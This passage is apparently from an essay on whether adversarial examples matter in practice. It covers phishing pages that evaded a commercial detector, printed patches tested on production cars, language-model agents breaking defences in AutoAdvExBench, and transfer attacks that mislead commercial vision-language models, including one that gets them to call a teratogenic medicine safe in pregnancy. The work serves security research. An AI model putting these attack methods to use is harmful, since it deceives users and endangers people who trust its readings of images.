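c / (c + r)

of all inputs. Compared with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the leading robust one loses 5.8 points on clean pictures and gains 73.7 under attack, so the break-even point is 7.3 percent. For the PGD-trained network in *PRBench*, compared with the ordinary one, it is 19 percent. Gilmer and colleagues give a figure of 7.1 percent for adversarial logit pairing, but this came from a ten-step attack, and other researchers found a way around that defence.

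The calculation treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that every attacker uses the attack in the test. Under these assumptions, the loss of accuracy would hardly ever be worthwhile for an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it might be for a fraud filter, because attackers supply much of what the filter has to catch.

### Phishing pages that got through

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or other company to steal passwords. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that compares a screenshot of each page with the real pages of well-known brands. The detector treats a page as phishing if it closely resembles a brand's page without being identical to a real one, and lets it through if the resemblance is weak. Human analysts review the pages in between, and the company uses their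 decisions to improve the detector.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 100 phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector of this type. The detector had missed more than 9,000 pages in one month. Two researchers judged how each of the 100 pages had avoided detection. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts.

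| Apparent tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. None of these tactics requires a gradient. Blurring, cropping and stretching account for 54 of the 147, and designers could test for these without having an attacker in mind. But if the detector identifies brands by their logos, making it more stable under blur will not help when a page has no logo.

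These counts support the reply, but they depend on the researchers' interpretation. A blurry logo could be a deliberate trick or a careless copy, and the researchers did not interview the phishers. The pages also show what worked against the detector at the time. Phishers have little reason to calculate gradients while a blurry logo is enough, but they might use more sophisticated attacks if the company fixed the simple failures.

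A phisher who fools the detector must also fool a person. Yuan and colleagues showed web pages to 470 people and asked which were genuine. Participants recognised ordinary phishing pages less often than those that had evaded the commercial detector. The phishers may therefore have lost some victims by evading the detector.

A careful phisher can evade a detector without making the page much less convincing to people. Yuan and colleagues made four kinds of changes that fooled a detector they had built, which reads a page's code instead of its screenshot. Adding typing errors made people more suspicious, but the other three changes, which included a new background image, left the pages about as convincing as before. Draganovic and colleagues asked 126 people to judge pages without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some of the pages that had evaded the commercial detector fooled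 nearly everyone, though others were easy to recognise.

By using analysts, the company also changes the order of moves the objection assumes, in which the designers fix their defence and the attacker then adapts. Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a large advantage when the attacker moves first. If phishers produce pages without studying the current detector, the company can collect examples and train on them. When both sides keep adapting, a defence can be useful without withstanding every future attack, provided the company can respond before the losses become too large.

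### Printed attacks on production cars

Many cars read traffic signs with a camera and display them to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's network in real driving, although they were prepared without access to that network. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on cars in general.

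The researchers used four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave five pairs of car and sign. They recreated three published attacks that use printed patches to hide a sign from the detector. They prepared each attack on two public networks, giving 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and network, and drove past each altered sign three times.

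| Attack | Success on other research networks, in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The attack that had transferred best between research networks fooled none of the cars. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. An attacker targeting that car model would have had a reliable method, despite the low average across all cars.

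Wang and colleagues think the average may be low partly because many cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. This memory suits ordinary driving, because a stop sign applies until the car has passed it, even if the camera stops detecting it.

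Memory makes it harder to hide a sign from a car and easier to fake one, because the car remembers a sign after a single detection. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once. If an attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, it hides a real sign with probability pⁿ and makes the car detect a false one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses n = 10.

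| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Above 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | Above 99.9% |

A patch that works in one video frame will probably work in the next, so real moments are not independent and the difference is smaller than in the table. Memory still helps one kind of attacker and hinders the other. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported range of about 50 to 90 percent to 6.6 percent or less, even with full access to the detector.

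However, memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on the road. The only car without it resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The cars' networks may have differed too much from the public ones for the attacks to work.

The tests cover only part of what an attacker could do. Wang and colleagues drove at five miles per hour in bright sunlight and tried only to hide signs, using attacks that were not adapted to any particular car or its memory. The low success rate is good evidence that published attacks do not work on cars in general, but weak evidence about an attacker who buys one model and practises on it. That attacker might also fake a sign, which the car's memory makes easier.

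### Automating the work of an expert

Adapting an attack to a defence has usually taken an expert's time. Tramèr and colleagues had to work out a separate approach for many of the thirteen defences they broke. If AI agents could do this work, attackers might have less reason to prefer simple methods.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well language models can break defences against adversarial examples. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to alter the pictures so that they fool the defence. The change to each pixel value is limited, to 8/255 of the full range for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The agent may write and run programs, check its results and try again.

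The researchers started with 612,495 scientific papers and used automatic filters to find 1,652 that might describe a defence against adversarial examples. From these they picked 211 by hand, looking for varied defences with public code. They could no longer get most of the code to run, even after hours of work, and ended up with 51 working versions of defences from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course. These use similar ideas, but their code is short, clear and written for students.

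An attack counts as successful if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half its clean value. Some defences should survive this test because they are fairly robust. The PGD-trained network in *PRBench*, for example, keeps more than half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. Even a perfect attacker might therefore score below 100 percent.

The table combines results from the first version of the paper (March 2025) and the final version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

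| Attacker | Student exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The best single-agent result on real defences rose from 21 to 30 percent between the two versions. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents can probably do better.

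The first version also reports how far the agents got through the four stages needed to attack a defence: getting the code to accept a picture and return scores, finding a usable gradient, making a one-step attack work, and extending it to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

Much of the difficulty came from outdated code rather than the robustness of the defences. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would have been 31 percent. Old code is a poor long-term defence, since the best agents' scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 4 to 55 percent in less than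 a year.

The agents did much worse when a defence masked its gradients. If the gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, they never found the right repair. Athalye and colleagues had solved this problem in 2018 with BPDA and EOT. Giving an agent the paper that had already broken the defence did not help much. The successful attacks in the first version were therefore mostly competent uses of standard methods. They show that routine testing had become cheap, but are weaker evidence that agents could adapt to an unfamiliar defence.

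Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 per defence. It broke 6 of the 51 real defences, so if these cost as much to attack as the exercises, each success cost about $4 in model fees, not counting the computer that ran the attacks. Even so, a small criminal group could afford to try every published defence, and designers could afford to test their own before publishing it.

The benchmark gives agents the defence's code, which the phishers in the earlier example did not have. Easier access to expertise helps attackers less when they cannot inspect the system, unless an attack prepared on another network also works on the target.

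### Old attacks on new vision-language models

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured how often such transfer attacks mislead leading commercial vision-language models. They used only well-known methods, to see how much an attacker could do with the simplest available tools.

In one test, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that a model would mistake each person for each of the other nine, which gave 90 pictures. In another, they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to make models call the events fake, and asked each model about each picture five times. The budget in both tests was 8/255.

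| Model | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person | Called a real event fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% | 47.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | Not reported | Not reported | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people | 67.5% |
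| Claude Opus 4.6 | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people | 37.5% |

Hiding someone's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. For seven of the eight historical photographs, every model labeled the event fake at least once in five tries.

Some of the errors could injure people. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects so that models would mistake it for a supplement for pregnant women. In all five tries, five of the six models tested said that it was safe during pregnancy. The sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the medicine and gave a warning. This attack needed a budget of 32/255 because the models could read the text on the box. Pictures with prominent text were generally harder to attack.

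These systems may provide the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find in 2018. A person who asks an assistant about a picture assumes that both of them see the same thing. If the picture looked strange, the person might distrust the answer, so a change that is hard to notice helps the attacker. The change doesn't always have to be invisible, because the person usually has no original to compare it with, although they may remember what a famous photograph looked like.

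Phishers avoided gradients while simpler methods worked, but the attacks on vision-language models use gradients from freely available networks and need little adaptation to the target. This weakens the claim that real attackers don't optimise. Zhang and colleagues carried out these attacks themselves, so their success rates show that the attacks are practical, but not that criminals or propagandists commonly use them.

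How well an attack transfers also depends on the systems involved. Printed patches made for research traffic-sign detectors rarely fooled cars, while altered digital pictures often fooled commercial assistants. Someone attacking an assistant controls the exact pixels it receives, whereas a printed patch has to work through a camera, from changing distances and angles, and on a system that may retain earlier detections.

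### Limiting what an attacker can learn

Turnbull and Čevora proposed limiting how often attackers can use a classifier, which would hinder those who have to learn about it from its answers. Suppose an attacker sees only the classifier's scores and estimates the gradient by changing one value in the picture at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an attack with 100 steps takes more than 300,000 queries, or about ten months with a limit of 1,000 queries a day. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could finish it within a day, and more efficient attacks need far fewer queries.

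Access limits can work better when a failed attempt has consequences. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media company might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited picture. An attacker then has few chances to learn from mistakes, so assuming unlimited access would exaggerate the danger.

A transfer attack avoids most of this difficulty because the attacker does the work on other networks. In the identity tests by Zhang and colleagues, between 22 and 54 percent of the pictures produced the chosen name. If an attacker's other pictures succeeded at the same rates, the attacker would need to try about two to five, on average, to find one that worked. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also block ordinary users. The attacker can also test the pictures privately, for example through a separate account, before showing anyone the one that works.

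A defender can also change the scores the system reports. If brightening a pixel lowers the score for "cat" from 0.9134 to 0.9131, the attacker learns that brightening it helps. If the system rounds both scores to 0.91, the attacker learns nothing from that step. A system could also adjust its scores to mislead the attacker about which changes help, while leaving the label unchanged.

Both methods are forms of gradient masking against an attacker without access to the network. They hide the slope but do not move the decision boundary. The attacker can still take larger steps, or ignore the scores and use only the labels. Working from labels alone usually takes more queries, so altering the scores is most useful when access is also limited.

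Monitoring for sequences of similar pictures can make adapting even harder. Under such monitoring, the OARS attack needed much more noise to succeed. That noise is a problem for an attacker whose picture must also convince a person, but it matters little to a pirate whose viewers will tolerate a bad picture.

None of these measures works when the attacker has their own copy of the system. Anyone who buys a car can drive it past printed signs as often as they like, and the outsiders who extracted NeuralHash could run it on their own computers without sending Apple any queries.
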